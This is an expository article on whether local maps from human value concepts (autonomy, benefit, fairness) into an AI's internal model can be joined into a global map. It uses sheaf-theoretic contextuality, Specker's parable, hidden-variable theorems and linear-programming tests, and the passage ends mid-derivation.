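# When local maps from human value concepts into an AI's model admit no global map

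## What it means for local concept maps to have no global map

People state what they value using human concepts, such as fairness, respect for a patient's wishes, and benefit. An AI system predicts the world with an internal model learned in training, which need not contain fairness or benefit as separate parts. Getting the system to act on human values therefore requires a translation between these concepts and the model. A *concept map* is a rule that provides this translation by assigning values of human concepts to states of the AI's model.

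Researchers can check a concept map only where they have examples, such as medical cases or cases where somebody divides a scarce resource. They may end up with several maps, each valid in its own setting, that agree wherever the settings overlap. Even then, there may be no single map that covers all the settings and agrees with every local map. Sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with joining local data into global data, describes this failure exactly. Researchers have published little that applies it to value concepts, so the main example below is invented.

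### Carrying values from one model to another

The translation problem appears in the AI literature as the *ontological crisis*, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. In an ontological crisis, the agent replaces its ontology and finds that its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all, which would leave the goal defined in terms of things the model lacks.

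Defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs could avoid the crisis, since those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build the agent care about changes in the world, and any input signal is only a proxy for those. He instead proposes a map φ from each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. If U assigns a utility to every old state, applying φ and then U gives a utility for every new state.

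De Blanc tried the idea on a toy corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, wants to stand at the right end, and then learns that it has five. His program searched for a φ, and for a second map in the opposite direction, such that each model could simulate the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the middle square almost evenly between the two inner squares of the old corridor. Under that map the right end has utility 1 and every other square has utility 0, which is what most people would want. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. He adds that humans face ontological crises too, and that it would help to know how they reinterpret their values in response.

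Later work makes the question of translation more precise. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that turns one belief model's representation of the world exactly into another's. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that learn models of the same environment with different hidden variables, and gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its variables are functions of the other's. It also argues, optimistically, that human concepts must largely converge because language works at all. That is decent evidence, but people mostly check their words against each other in particular settings, which tests for local agreement. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues, as a design principle rather than a finding, that state representations have to be aligned before values,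 and that current training methods work in applications where the representations already match tacitly.

De Blanc's φ covers every state of the new model at once. Someone with only a few local maps first has to ask whether such a φ exists.

### Definitions in words

A *context* is a set of concepts that can be read together using a single valid map. In some applications, a context is instead a region of the AI's states. A *cover* is a set of contexts that together include every concept at issue. A *local map* is a concept map that is valid in only one context. A *compatible family* has one local description for each context, and any two of these descriptions agree on whatever they share. A *global map* gives each concept one reading, the same in all contexts, and reproduces all the local maps.

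A compatible family of local descriptions is *contextual* when no global description reproduces it. Abramsky (2020) illustrates this in *Contextuality* with the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a triangle made of three solid beams. If any one corner is covered, the rest looks like an object that could be built. Each joint is possible on its own and each beam matches its neighbours, but no solid object has all three joints.

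### A case in which the pieces fit

In one example, three concepts (autonomy, benefit and fairness) each either hold (1) or do not hold (0) in a given decision. One local map covers autonomy and benefit in care decisions, and another covers benefit and fairness in allocation decisions. The two contexts share only benefit.

*The sheaf-theoretic structure of non-locality and contextuality* (Abramsky and Brandenburger, 2011) supplied the vocabulary for such cases. A *section* over a set of concepts (measurements, in the paper) assigns one value to each concept in the set. For example, "autonomy 1, benefit 0" is one of the four sections over the care pair. *Restriction* means forgetting some of the concepts, so this section restricts to "benefit 0" on benefit alone. A *presheaf* attaches a collection of possible data to every set of concepts, together with a restriction from each set to each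 of its subsets. Restricting in two steps must give the same result as restricting in one, and restricting from a set to itself must change nothing.

Single assignments always combine if they agree on the concepts they share. For example, if the care map gives "autonomy 1, benefit 0" for some decision and the allocation map gives "benefit 0, fairness 1" for the same decision, they agree on benefit and combine into "autonomy 1, benefit 0, fairness 1". A presheaf in which every compatible family combines like this, in exactly one way, is a *sheaf*.

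Often, though, nobody has readings from all the contexts on the same decision. What people have is a record for each context, which gives the share of decisions in which each combination of values came up. The data over a set of concepts is then a probability distribution d on the sections over that set. To restrict d to a smaller set U, one adds up the probabilities of all the sections that look the same on U:

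$$d|_U(s) = \sum_{s'|_U = s} d(s')$$

Statisticians know this as taking a marginal. Two records, $e_C$ for context C and $e_{C'}$ for context C′, are compatible if they have the same marginal on the concepts they share:

$$e_C|_{C \cap C'} = e_{C'}|_{C \cap C'}$$

A *global section* is a distribution d over assignments to all the concepts such that $d|_C = e_C$ for every context C. It is the frequency-level counterpart of a global map.

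Suppose that exactly one of autonomy and benefit holds in every care decision, each half the time, and that the same is true of benefit and fairness in allocation decisions. Both records give benefit a frequency of 1/2, so they are compatible. They also have a global section, in which (autonomy, benefit, fairness) is (1, 0, 1) for half of all decisions and (0, 1, 0) for the other half. Dropping fairness from this distribution gives exactly the care record, and dropping autonomy gives exactly the allocation record. No other distribution over the three concepts gives both records. It implies that autonomy and fairness always have the same value, which is not in either record.

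### Three concepts read in pairs

Suppose a third local map reads autonomy and fairness in enforcement decisions, and that here too exactly one of the two holds, each half the time. The full data are as follows.

| Setting | Concepts read | Both hold | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | autonomy, benefit | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Allocation | benefit, fairness | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
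| Enforcement | autonomy, fairness | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that autonomy, benefit and fairness really behave this way. They are useful because the reader can check everything by hand.

Care and allocation share benefit, allocation and enforcement share fairness, and care and enforcement share autonomy. Each shared concept holds with frequency 1/2 in both rows where it appears. So the three records form a compatible family, and a researcher who compared them two at a time would find nothing wrong.

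None of the eight possible assignments of values to the three concepts satisfies all three records. If autonomy holds, the care record implies that benefit does not, the allocation record then implies that fairness does, and the enforcement record then implies that autonomy does not, which is a contradiction. If autonomy does not hold, the same steps imply that benefit holds, fairness does not, and autonomy does, which is also a contradiction.

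No global section exists either, because any distribution over the eight assignments gives positive probability to at least one of them, and every assignment contains a pair of values that the table rules out. Abramsky and Brandenburger call this *strong contextuality*, meaning that no assignment of values to all the concepts is possible in every context at once. In weaker cases, some assignments are possible in every context, but no mixture of them gives the right frequencies.

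One can still impose a global reading, but it will get some decisions wrong. The distribution from the two-context case, half 1, 0, 1 and half 0, 1, 0, reproduces care and allocation perfectly but gets every enforcement decision wrong. Spreading the error across the settings helps a little. Suppose we exclude the two assignments in which all three concepts have the same value and give the other six equal probability. Each concept still holds half the time, but a third of the decisions in each setting are wrong. This is a serious difficulty for someone in de Blanc's position, because averaging a utility function that depends on all three concepts together requires a distribution over all three, and no such distribution matches the records.

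The three maps in this example agree in their frequencies, which is weaker than agreeing on each single decision. If they gave matching values for the same state of the AI's model, one could write those values side by side as before, and there would be no failure. It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary computer can produce such data at all, since one can copy and read its state any number of times.

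### Specker's boxes

The example has the form of a triangle that goes back to *The logic of non-simultaneously decidable propositions* (1960), by the mathematician Ernst Specker. Specker presented it as a parable, which is translated and analysed in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010). An Assyrian seer does not want his daughter to marry. He shows each suitor three closed boxes and asks him to predict which of them contain a gem. With three boxes and only two possible contents, every prediction marks at least two boxes alike, both full or both empty. The seer tells the suitor to open two boxes he marked alike, and one always turns out to be full and the other empty. A suitor who guesses at random should be right about both boxes one time in four, but no suitor ever is.

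Full and empty boxes correspond to "holds" and "does not hold", and the three pairs of boxes to the three kinds of decision. In both cases, a simple count also gives the contradiction. Each box belongs to two pairs, so adding up the full boxes in each pair counts every full box twice and gives an even total. If each of the three pairs had exactly one full box, the total would be three, which is odd. *A Proof of Specker's Principle* (2023) uses the seer as its main toy example and describes the difficulty as the lack of a joint distribution that gives each of the three events a probability of 1/2. No two of the events ever occur together, so their probabilities in a joint distribution could add up to at most 1, but three probabilities of 1/2 add up to 3/2.

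In the parable, the daughter settles the matter by opening two boxes that her favourite had marked differently. His marks are correct, but she then cannot open the third box. Liang and colleagues treat the stuck box as important, because if anyone could open all three, two of them would have to match. They also mention an ordinary mechanism that would give the same results, hidden under the table and moving the gems according to which boxes the suitor opens. For concept maps, this kind of explanation should be considered from the start. A reading of fairness might differ when taken alongside autonomy rather than benefit simply because the question has changed.

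### From quantum theory to a general definition

Specker was interested in quantum physics, where some measurements exclude others, and in whether logic might depend on such facts. The review *From the problem of Future Contingents to Peres-Mermin square experiments* (2021) traces this attitude to his teacher Ferdinand Gonseth, whose sentence "Logic is in the first place a natural science" is the epigraph of Specker's article. The physicist John Bell proved the best-known result of the field in 1964. In his setting, two distant experimenters each choose one of several measurements. Neither experimenter's results depend on the other's choice, so the local statistics are compatible, but quantum theory predicts cases in which no joint distribution over all the measurements reproduces them. Experiments have confirmed these predictions many times, and Abramsky cites several tests from 2015 that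 closed the known loopholes. In 1967 Simon Kochen and Specker proved a companion theorem, which shows that quantum measurements cannot all be given fixed outcomes that are independent of what else is measured alongside them.

In 2011, Abramsky and Brandenburger gave a common form to these results, which for decades had looked like separate arguments about particles. They take a table of local statistics, require it to be a compatible family, and identify contextuality with the absence of a global section. Arthur Fine had earlier connected Bell's problem with the extension of probability distributions, and their sheaf account generalises that connection to any cover. They also prove that a global section exists exactly when a certain kind of hidden variable can explain the table. For each value of that variable, each measurement must have its own outcome probabilities, which do not depend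 on the context and which multiply to give the joint probabilities. In the concept-map setting, the hidden variable would be an underlying fact about each decision that determines the readings for autonomy, benefit and fairness, whichever pair someone reads.

Concept maps borrow only this mathematical form, so using them doesn't require assuming that quantum effects play a part in human judgement or in a computer chip. Abramsky and Brandenburger define their terms without using quantum mechanics, and Abramsky stresses that contextuality "is in the data" and presupposes no particular theory of where the data came from. The triangle, for example, cannot arise from quantum observables in their framework, because observables that can be measured together in every pair can also be measured all at once, which would mean that all three boxes could be opened together.

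Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox*, find the same structure outside physics. It appears in databases whose tables agree pairwise but do not come from any single larger table, in constraint problems without a solution, and in *liar cycles*. A liar cycle is a ring of sentences in which each states that the next is true, except that the last states that the first is false. The three-concept example becomes a liar cycle of length three if we replace benefit with its opposite, "no benefit". The care record then makes autonomy equal to "no benefit", the allocation record makes "no benefit" equal to fairness, and the enforcement record makes fairness the opposite of autonomy.

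The definition is general enough that its tests apply to any table of local frequencies, whether the rows come from measurements of photons or from a language model's answers about fairness. One test turns the search for a global section into a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve for small covers. Another uses cohomology, a tool from topology, which can sometimes prove that no global section exists without a search through all the assignments.

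## When such a failure is possible

Whether local concept maps can fail to join depends on whether a researcher divides the AI's states into regions, with one map for each, or the concepts into groups, with one record for each. Maps on regions always join if they agree exactly wherever the regions overlap. Records on groups may not join, because two records can agree on how often a shared concept holds without agreeing on any single case.

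### Contexts as regions of states

Let S be the set of the AI's states, and let the regions S₁, …, Sₙ cover S. For every state in region Sᵢ, a local map fᵢ gives the value of every concept, for example "autonomy 1, benefit 0, fairness 1". Suppose fᵢ(s) = fⱼ(s) whenever s lies in both Sᵢ and Sⱼ.

Now define F(s) as fᵢ(s), where Sᵢ is any region that contains s. At least one region does, because the regions cover S. If several do, their maps all give s the same value, so the choice doesn't matter. F is therefore a function on all of S that equals fᵢ on each Sᵢ. It is the only such function, because any other would also have to equal fᵢ(s) at every s. Abramsky and Brandenburger call this fact "quite trivial", and it holds for any number of regions, including three that overlap in a ring.

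The proof requires the maps to agree exactly and in the same labels, so it does not cover maps that agree only approximately or only after relabelling. It also shows only that F is a function, so F may not preserve cause and effect, or even be linear. For example, suppose the states lie on a line, and one map equals 0 for x ≤ 0 while another equals x for x ≥ 0. Both maps are linear and they agree at 0, but the joined map bends there, so it is not linear.

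Local maps are also easy to join when their regions overlap little. If no state lies in two regions, the maps agree automatically, and F could map fairness to equal shares in one region and to reward for effort in another. F would formally be a valid global map, though few people would say that it tracks one concept.

### Contexts as sets of concepts

With groups of concepts, the local data are usually frequencies, as in the three invented records for care, allocation and enforcement. Individual decisions cannot be identified in those records, so every pair of records could match and the three could still have no global section.

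The same can happen with records that list only which combinations of values occur. Abramsky and Brandenburger show that if such lists have no global version, the frequencies have none either, since any joint distribution would supply a joint list. Some tables, however, have a joint list but no joint distribution.

Some kinds of local data fail to join even for a single case. *Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality* (Sheng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example based on the Penrose tribar, where the local data on each pair of edges is which edge looks closer to the viewer. Edge B looks closer than A, C looks closer than B, and A looks closer than C. Any two of these orderings share only one edge, and a single edge can be ordered in only one way, so they agree where they overlap. But no ordering of all three edges contains all three local orderings. A researcher who reads priorities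 off a model could meet the same problem if benefit outranks autonomy in care, fairness outranks benefit in allocation, and autonomy outranks fairness in enforcement. The proof for regions doesn't help here, because an ordering relates concepts to each other and doesn't give each concept its own value.

### The objection that an AI has only one state

An AI's model runs on an ordinary computer, which has one state at any moment. We would expect each concept to have one value in that state, whether or not anybody reads it. If so, a joint distribution of these values must exist, and contextuality is a problem only for quantum physics.

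There is a true result behind this objection, and it is easy to derive. Suppose that each concept i is a fixed function fᵢ of the state, and that every context samples states from the same distribution μ. Put the functions side by side as F(s) = (f₁(s), …, fₙ(s)), and let d(v) be the probability of drawing a state whose full list of values is v:

$$d(v) = \mu(\{s : F(s) = v\})$$

The prediction for a context C is the sum of d over all values of the concepts outside C. This sum is the probability that fᵢ(s) = vᵢ for every concept i in C, which is exactly what someone reading those concepts would record. So d is a global section and F is a global map. The triangle could not arise, because none of the eight possible assignments fits all three of its records.

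Real readings may also be noisy. The hidden-variable theorem of Abramsky and Brandenburger covers this case and shows how much the objection has to assume. Let λ stand for whatever underlies the readings, such as the AI's state. According to the theorem, the tables with a global section are exactly those of the form

$$e_C(v) = \sum_\lambda h(\lambda) \prod_{i \in C} p_i(v_i \mid \lambda)$$

where h(λ) is the probability of λ, and pᵢ(vᵢ | λ) is the probability that concept i reads vᵢ given λ. The formula contains three assumptions. The distribution h is the same in every context, which physicists call *λ-independence*. The probabilities pᵢ do not depend on which other concepts someone reads, which they call *parameter independence*. Finally, once λ is fixed, the readings are statistically independent, so their probabilities multiply.

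Both directions of the theorem have short proofs. Given a global section d, let λ be a complete assignment of values, drawn with probability d, and let each reading report the value in that assignment. This gives the formula with every pᵢ equal to 0 or 1. In the other direction, extend the product from the concepts in C to all the concepts:

$$d(v) = \sum_\lambda h(\lambda) \prod_{i} p_i(v_i \mid \lambda)$$

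This is a distribution over complete assignments. Summing it over the readings of the concepts outside C turns each of their factors into 1, because the probabilities of a concept's possible readings sum to 1. This leaves the formula for e_C.

Independent noise therefore cannot create contextuality, and neither can shared noise that behaves the same way in every context. For instance, if a language model's random seed affects two readings at once, we can count the seed as part of λ and apply the theorem again.

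### Readings that depend on the context

The objection fails if any of its assumptions is false, and an ordinary computer need not satisfy them all. For example, a machine can have two states, 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2. When someone asks about a pair of concepts, in state 0 it reports that only the first holds, and in state 1 it reports that only the second holds.

| State | Care (autonomy, benefit) | Allocation (benefit, fairness) | Enforcement (autonomy, fairness) |
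|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

This produces the strongly contextual table from the invented example. Autonomy and fairness have consistent readings on every state, so the conflict is only in benefit. When the state is 0, benefit reads 0 in care and 1 in allocation, and these values swap when the state is 1. The two readings of benefit therefore always disagree, even though each value occurs as often in care as in allocation.

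A machine of this kind can reproduce any family of records, compatible or not. Its state can be a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each context divides that interval into pieces, one for each combination of values, with lengths equal to the recorded probabilities. The reading in that context is the combination whose piece contains the number.

In *A Classification of Hidden-Variable Properties* (2007), Brandenburger and Yanofsky use only classical probability to set out which assumptions one has to give up. They distinguish two kinds of determinism. Under *strong determinism*, λ and the choice of a measurement fix its outcome. Under *weak determinism*, fixing the outcomes takes both λ and the full set of measurements, so a reading of benefit may depend on whether it is measured with autonomy or fairness. They show that any table can be reproduced by a hidden-variable model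 that satisfies weak determinism and λ-independence, as the two-state machine does. They prove this for rational probabilities and sketch the extension to all others. *Relational Hidden Variables and Non-Locality* (2010) gives a corresponding result for records of which outcomes are possible.

Their other existence theorem keeps strong determinism and gives up λ-independence, so the readings are fixed but the states vary with the context. Suppose that every decision has definite values for autonomy, benefit and fairness. Care decisions are half (1, 0, 0) and half (0, 1, 0), allocation decisions are half (0, 1, 0) and half (0, 0, 1), and enforcement decisions are half (1, 0, 0) and half (0, 0, 1). These produce the same three records as the triangle, but here one fixed map reads all three concepts correctly in every decision, and only the mixture of decisions changes.

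A contextual table can prove that no concept map works on every state only if the contexts sampled the same states. The rows of the invented table come from care, allocation and enforcement decisions, which may have sampled different states.

### Where the context enters

How to describe a dependence on context is partly a choice. *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (Kim, 2026) lists three ways for a classical model to represent it. The state can include the relevant facts about the context, the rule that produces responses can use the context directly, or an auxiliary variable can carry the information while the state and the rule stay the same. In a language model, the prompt that sets the context also changes the activations, the numbers that the model's units produce while it processes an input. A researcher who treats the activations as the state will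 say that the states vary with the context, while one who treats the underlying case as the state can describe the same computation by saying that the readings vary.

Kim also calculates a minimum for the auxiliary variable. Let C be the context, S the shared state, O the response and M the auxiliary variable, and suppose that C affects O only through S and M. Then

$$I(C;M \mid S) \ge I(C;O \mid S)$$

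The right-hand side is the information, in bits, that the response carries about the context once the state is known. The left-hand side is the same quantity for the auxiliary variable. In Kim's illustration, a person with a fixed amount of evidence from memory calls an item "old" with probability 0.8 under one payoff rule and 0.2 under another. If the rules are equally common, the auxiliary variable must carry at least 0.278 bits about which one applies. In the two-state machine, the reading of benefit reveals the context completely once the state is known, so the minimum is one bit if care and allocation are equally common.

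Kim warns that a positive value does not by itself establish contextuality. People's answers may change with payoffs even when a global section is possible. The quantity does show that a classical system needs little information to produce context-dependent readings, since one bit was enough for the strongest kind of failure.

### Reading several concepts from one state

If researchers can inspect the AI's activations, they can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads concepts from them. They can save the activations for one input and run any number of probes on them, in any order. If a care probe reads autonomy and benefit, an allocation probe reads benefit and fairness, and an enforcement probe reads autonomy and fairness, each saved state gives six readings, two for each concept. When the two readings of each concept agree on every state, the probes, which are fixed functions of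 the activations, together give a global map. When they don't, the researchers can see which concept's readings disagree and on which states. In the two-state machine, they would find that the two readings of benefit disagree on the first state they checked.

Quantum measurements do not allow this comparison. *Warring Contextualities* (Bozzetto and Hance, 2026) gives two ways to understand the Kochen–Specker theorem. Either a measured value does not exist before the measurement, or it depends on which compatible quantities are measured with it. A probe's output, in contrast, is a function of numbers in memory, and running another probe does not change those numbers.

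So the classical objection is mostly right for open activations. A joint record of the outputs always exists, but a probe produces an output on any input, including inputs unlike those it was checked on. Running the care probe on an allocation decision gives a reading of benefit, but that reading may not mean anything. If it doesn't, the disagreement may show only that someone used the probe outside its context.

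Researchers also sometimes cannot read everything jointly. When they ask a language model about fairness and then about autonomy, its first answer becomes part of the input for the second question. They can instead ask each question separately from the same saved state. The separate answers may differ from those the model gives when asked both questions together, and the paired answers may be the ones that matter in use. People are harder to study this way because nobody can restore them to an earlier state.

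Having access only to a model's outputs is another obstacle. A user of a commercial model sees its text but cannot save or compare its activations. Sending the same prompt again may give a different answer because sampling is random or because the company has since changed the model. The user can estimate how often each answer occurs in each context, but cannot compare two readings of benefit on the same state.

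Finally, the contexts may involve different cases, as with decisions about care and decisions about allocation. Some cases may not make sense in both settings. When possible, researchers should present the same cases in every context, because otherwise a change in the mixture of cases can look like a failure of the maps.

### Why two contexts always fit together

Researchers who have only frequencies can still rule out an obstruction in some designs before collecting any data. Two compatible records always have a global section. For care and allocation, with values a, b and f for autonomy, benefit and fairness, one solution is

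$$d(a,b,f) = \frac{e_{\text{care}}(a,b)\; e_{\text{alloc}}(b,f)}{e(b)}$$

where e(b) is the shared frequency of b, and d is 0 whenever e(b) is 0. Adding up over f leaves the care record, because the allocation probabilities for a given b add up to e(b). Adding up over a leaves the allocation record for the same reason. The review *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes this method of gluing along the overlap for a chain of three variables.

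For example, suppose that in care decisions, both autonomy and benefit hold in 40% of cases, only autonomy in 10%, only benefit in 20%, and neither in 30%. In allocation decisions, both benefit and fairness hold in 30% of cases, only benefit in 30%, only fairness in 10%, and neither in 30%. Benefit has a frequency of 60% in both records. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 20% for all three concepts together, and 22.5% for autonomy and fairness together, with or without benefit. But the records are consistent with any figure from 10% to 40% for autonomy and fairness together. The formula assumes that the two are independent once benefit is known, and the data do not support that assumption over the alternatives.

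A global section can exist even when the local maps disagree on states. Without the enforcement context, the two-state machine's records for care and allocation are compatible and have a global section, but its two readings of benefit disagree on every state.

In *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, Sargsyan (2026) verifies a similar contrast between two contexts and three, using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. Two mechanisms that agree on a shared target always combine into one that consists of their matching pairs. But data from three contexts can agree in every pair and still have no global model. Sargsyan concludes that building causal models in parts requires a global consistency check, but verifies the failure on a minimal example and does not say how common it is.

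### The cycle check

In 1962 the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev showed that every compatible family of distributions on a cover has a global section if and only if the cover is *acyclic*. He came to the problem through coalition games, according to *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables* (2025). Whether a cover can produce an obstruction therefore depends only on which concepts are read together, not on the frequencies.

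*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014) gives a simple version of the check, called Graham reduction. It uses only maximal contexts, meaning those not contained in a larger one.

1. Find a maximal context with at least one concept that belongs to no other maximal context.
2. Delete all such concepts from it.
3. Remove any context that is now contained in another, and repeat.

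The cover is acyclic if this process eventually deletes everything. Barbosa notes that database theory uses the same condition, with tables as the contexts and columns as the concepts. If the tables are arranged acyclically and every two of them agree on their shared columns, a single table contains them all.

The chain of contexts {autonomy, benefit}, {benefit, fairness} and {fairness, honesty} is acyclic, because we can reduce it to nothing. Autonomy appears only in the first context, so we delete it. This leaves {benefit}, which we remove because {benefit, fairness} contains it. Benefit now appears in only one context, so we delete it too. This leaves {fairness}, which we remove because {fairness, honesty} contains it. Only the last context remains, so we can delete both of its concepts. We can then build a global section by reversing these steps and gluing on one record at a time with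 the formula for two contexts.

In the triangle {autonomy, benefit}, {benefit, fairness}, {autonomy, fairness}, every concept belongs to two contexts, so the check stops without deleting anything. Vorob'ev's theorem then implies that some compatible family on this cover has no global section, and the invented table is an example. Some other families on the same cover do have one. If each pair of concepts behaves like two independent coin tosses, for instance, three independent tosses give a global section.

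Reading more concepts together can remove a cycle. Suppose researchers read four concepts in the pairs {autonomy, benefit}, {benefit, fairness}, {fairness, honesty} and {honesty, autonomy}. The check fails because each concept again belongs to two contexts. If they can instead read {autonomy, fairness, benefit} and {autonomy, fairness, honesty}, there are only two contexts, and compatible records can always be joined. This requires reading autonomy and fairness together with each of the other two concepts, but not reading all four at once. Barbosa uses a cover of this shape to explain why some averages of quantum measurements always have a global section.

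A cover can also be cyclic without containing an obvious ring of pairs. In *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026), the contexts are all the sets that leave out exactly one concept, and covers of this kind had a central role in Vorob'ev's proof. With four concepts, the contexts are the four possible triples. Suppose that in each triple either none of the concepts holds or exactly two do, with the four possible outcomes equally likely. Any two concepts then behave like independent fair coin tosses in both triples that contain them, so the records are compatible. But the only assignment to all four concepts that fits every triple is the one in which none of them holds. Since each concept holds half the time in the records, no joint distribution can match them. This remains true if one of the four triples is removed, because the concept shared by the other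 three could still never hold.

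## Testing directly for a global map

When a cover contains a cycle, whether the local maps fit together depends on the recorded frequencies. Abramsky and Brandenburger express this question as a system of linear equations, with one unknown for each way of assigning values to all the concepts at once. Any solution with no negative numbers is a global section.

### The linear test

1. Tabulate each context, writing down how often each combination of values occurred.
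2. Compare the marginals of every two contexts on the concepts they share. If any differ, no global section exists, because the marginals of a single distribution always agree.
3. List every global assignment, meaning every way of giving one value to each concept.
4. Build the *incidence matrix* M, with a row for each combination in each context and a column for each global assignment. An entry is 1 if the assignment contains the combination, and 0 otherwise.
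5. Put the recorded frequencies in a list v, in the same order as the rows, and look for non-negative weights b such that Mb = v.

The list b gives one weight to each global assignment. Each row of Mb = v corresponds to one combination and requires the weights of the assignments containing it to add up to its recorded frequency. Every assignment contains exactly one combination from each context, and the frequencies in a context add up to 1, so the weights must also add up to 1.

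For autonomy, benefit and fairness, M has 12 rows and 8 columns. The column headings below give the values of the three concepts in that order, and the last column is v for the invented triangle.

| Setting and combination | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care: both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Care: only autonomy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
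| Care: only benefit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Care: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Allocation: both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allocation: only benefit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Allocation: only fairness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Allocation: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enforcement: both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
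| Enforcement: only autonomy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Enforcement: only fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Enforcement: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six rows have frequency 0. Since no weight is negative, both weights in each of those rows must be 0. The six rows together involve all eight columns, so every weight must be 0. But the other rows require weights that add up to 1/2, so the system has no solution.

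The equations would have a solution if negative weights were allowed, with 1/4 on each of the six assignments with mixed values and −1/4 on each of 111 and 000. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that a signed solution exists exactly when the family is compatible. Without the condition that b is non-negative, the equations would therefore test only whether the marginals agree.

The list of columns is also an assumption. A researcher can delete columns containing combinations of values she thinks are impossible in principle, but this can change the result. *ConteXtuAlity* (Vallée, 2026) presents a Python package that builds M and runs the calculations described below. In one of its examples, the records of four measurements fit a single global assignment exactly. Adding a rule that two measurements in the same context cannot both give 1 excludes that assignment, and then no part of the records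 has a global description.

### Three grades of contextuality

*Probabilistic* contextuality is the general case, in which no global section exists. The other two grades depend only on which combinations occur at all. *On the Cohomology of Contextuality* (2017) defines *logical* contextuality as the case where some combination that occurs in one context cannot be extended to an assignment that is possible in every context. In *strong* contextuality, as in the triangle, no assignment is possible in every context. Strong contextuality implies logical contextuality, which implies probabilistic contextuality, and neither implication can be reversed.

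For a case that is logical but not strong, suppose autonomy and benefit always match in care decisions, benefit and fairness always match in allocation decisions, and autonomy and fairness are independent in enforcement decisions. Suppose also that each concept holds half the time in every setting, so the records are compatible. The case is not strong because the assignments 111 and 000 are possible in every setting. It is logical because a quarter of enforcement decisions have autonomy without fairness, and no global assignment can contain that combination, since autonomy would have to equal benefit, and benefit fairness.

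Abramsky and Brandenburger find all three grades in quantum physics. The table they use to prove Bell's theorem is only probabilistically contextual, a table from Lucien Hardy is logically contextual, and a family of tables for three or more particles is strongly contextual.

### The contextual fraction

A yes-or-no answer is of limited use when records are noisy. Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, ask instead how much of the data a global description can account for. They replace the equation with an inequality and make the weights as large as possible:

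$$\text{maximise } \sum_g b_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad Mb \le v, \quad b \ge 0$$

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The greatest total weight is the non-contextual fraction, and the *contextual fraction* is 1 minus that total. The contextual fraction is 0 when a global section exists and 1 exactly when the data are strongly contextual. If some assignment is possible in every context, it can receive a weight equal to the smallest recorded frequency among its combinations, so the contextual fraction is less than 1. If no such assignment exists, every assignment includes a combination with frequency 0, so every weight must be 0 and the contextual fraction is 1.

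For a compatible family e, the result also splits the records into two parts:

$$e = (1 - \mathrm{CF})\, e^{NC} + \mathrm{CF}\, e^{SC}$$

Here CF is the contextual fraction, the first part has a global section, and the second is strongly contextual. The contextual fraction is unique, though more than one such split may exist.

Abramsky and colleagues connect the fraction to the inequalities physicists use to test for contextuality. Each inequality says that some weighted sum of the recorded frequencies is at most R for every family with a global section. If S is the recorded value of the sum and A is the largest value it could take when no global section is required, the normalised violation is (S − R)/(A − R). The contextual fraction equals the largest normalised violation of any such inequality.

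### The example with noise

Real concepts would rarely exclude each other as perfectly as they do in the triangle. Suppose instead that, with probability p, exactly one of the two concepts in each setting holds, and it is equally likely to be either one. Otherwise, both hold or neither does, with equal probability. Each concept still holds half the time, so the records are compatible for every p.

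As with Specker's boxes, any assignment gives at least two of the three concepts the same value, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. In a global section, the three pairs' probabilities of differing therefore add up to at most 2, so 3p ≤ 2.

A global section exists for every p up to 2/3. If the six mixed assignments are equally likely, each pair differs with probability 2/3, and if only 111 and 000 occur, no pair differs. Mixing these two distributions, with weight 3p/2 on the first, makes each pair differ with probability p.

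Above 2/3, one can write the records $e_p$ as a mixture of the records for 2/3 and the original triangle, where p is 1:

$$e_p = 3(1-p)\, e_{2/3} + (3p-2)\, e_1$$

The share with a global section is therefore at least 3(1 − p). It cannot be larger. If a share λ has a global section, on average at most two pairs differ in that share and at most three in the rest, so

$$3p \le 2\lambda + 3(1-\lambda) = 3 - \lambda$$

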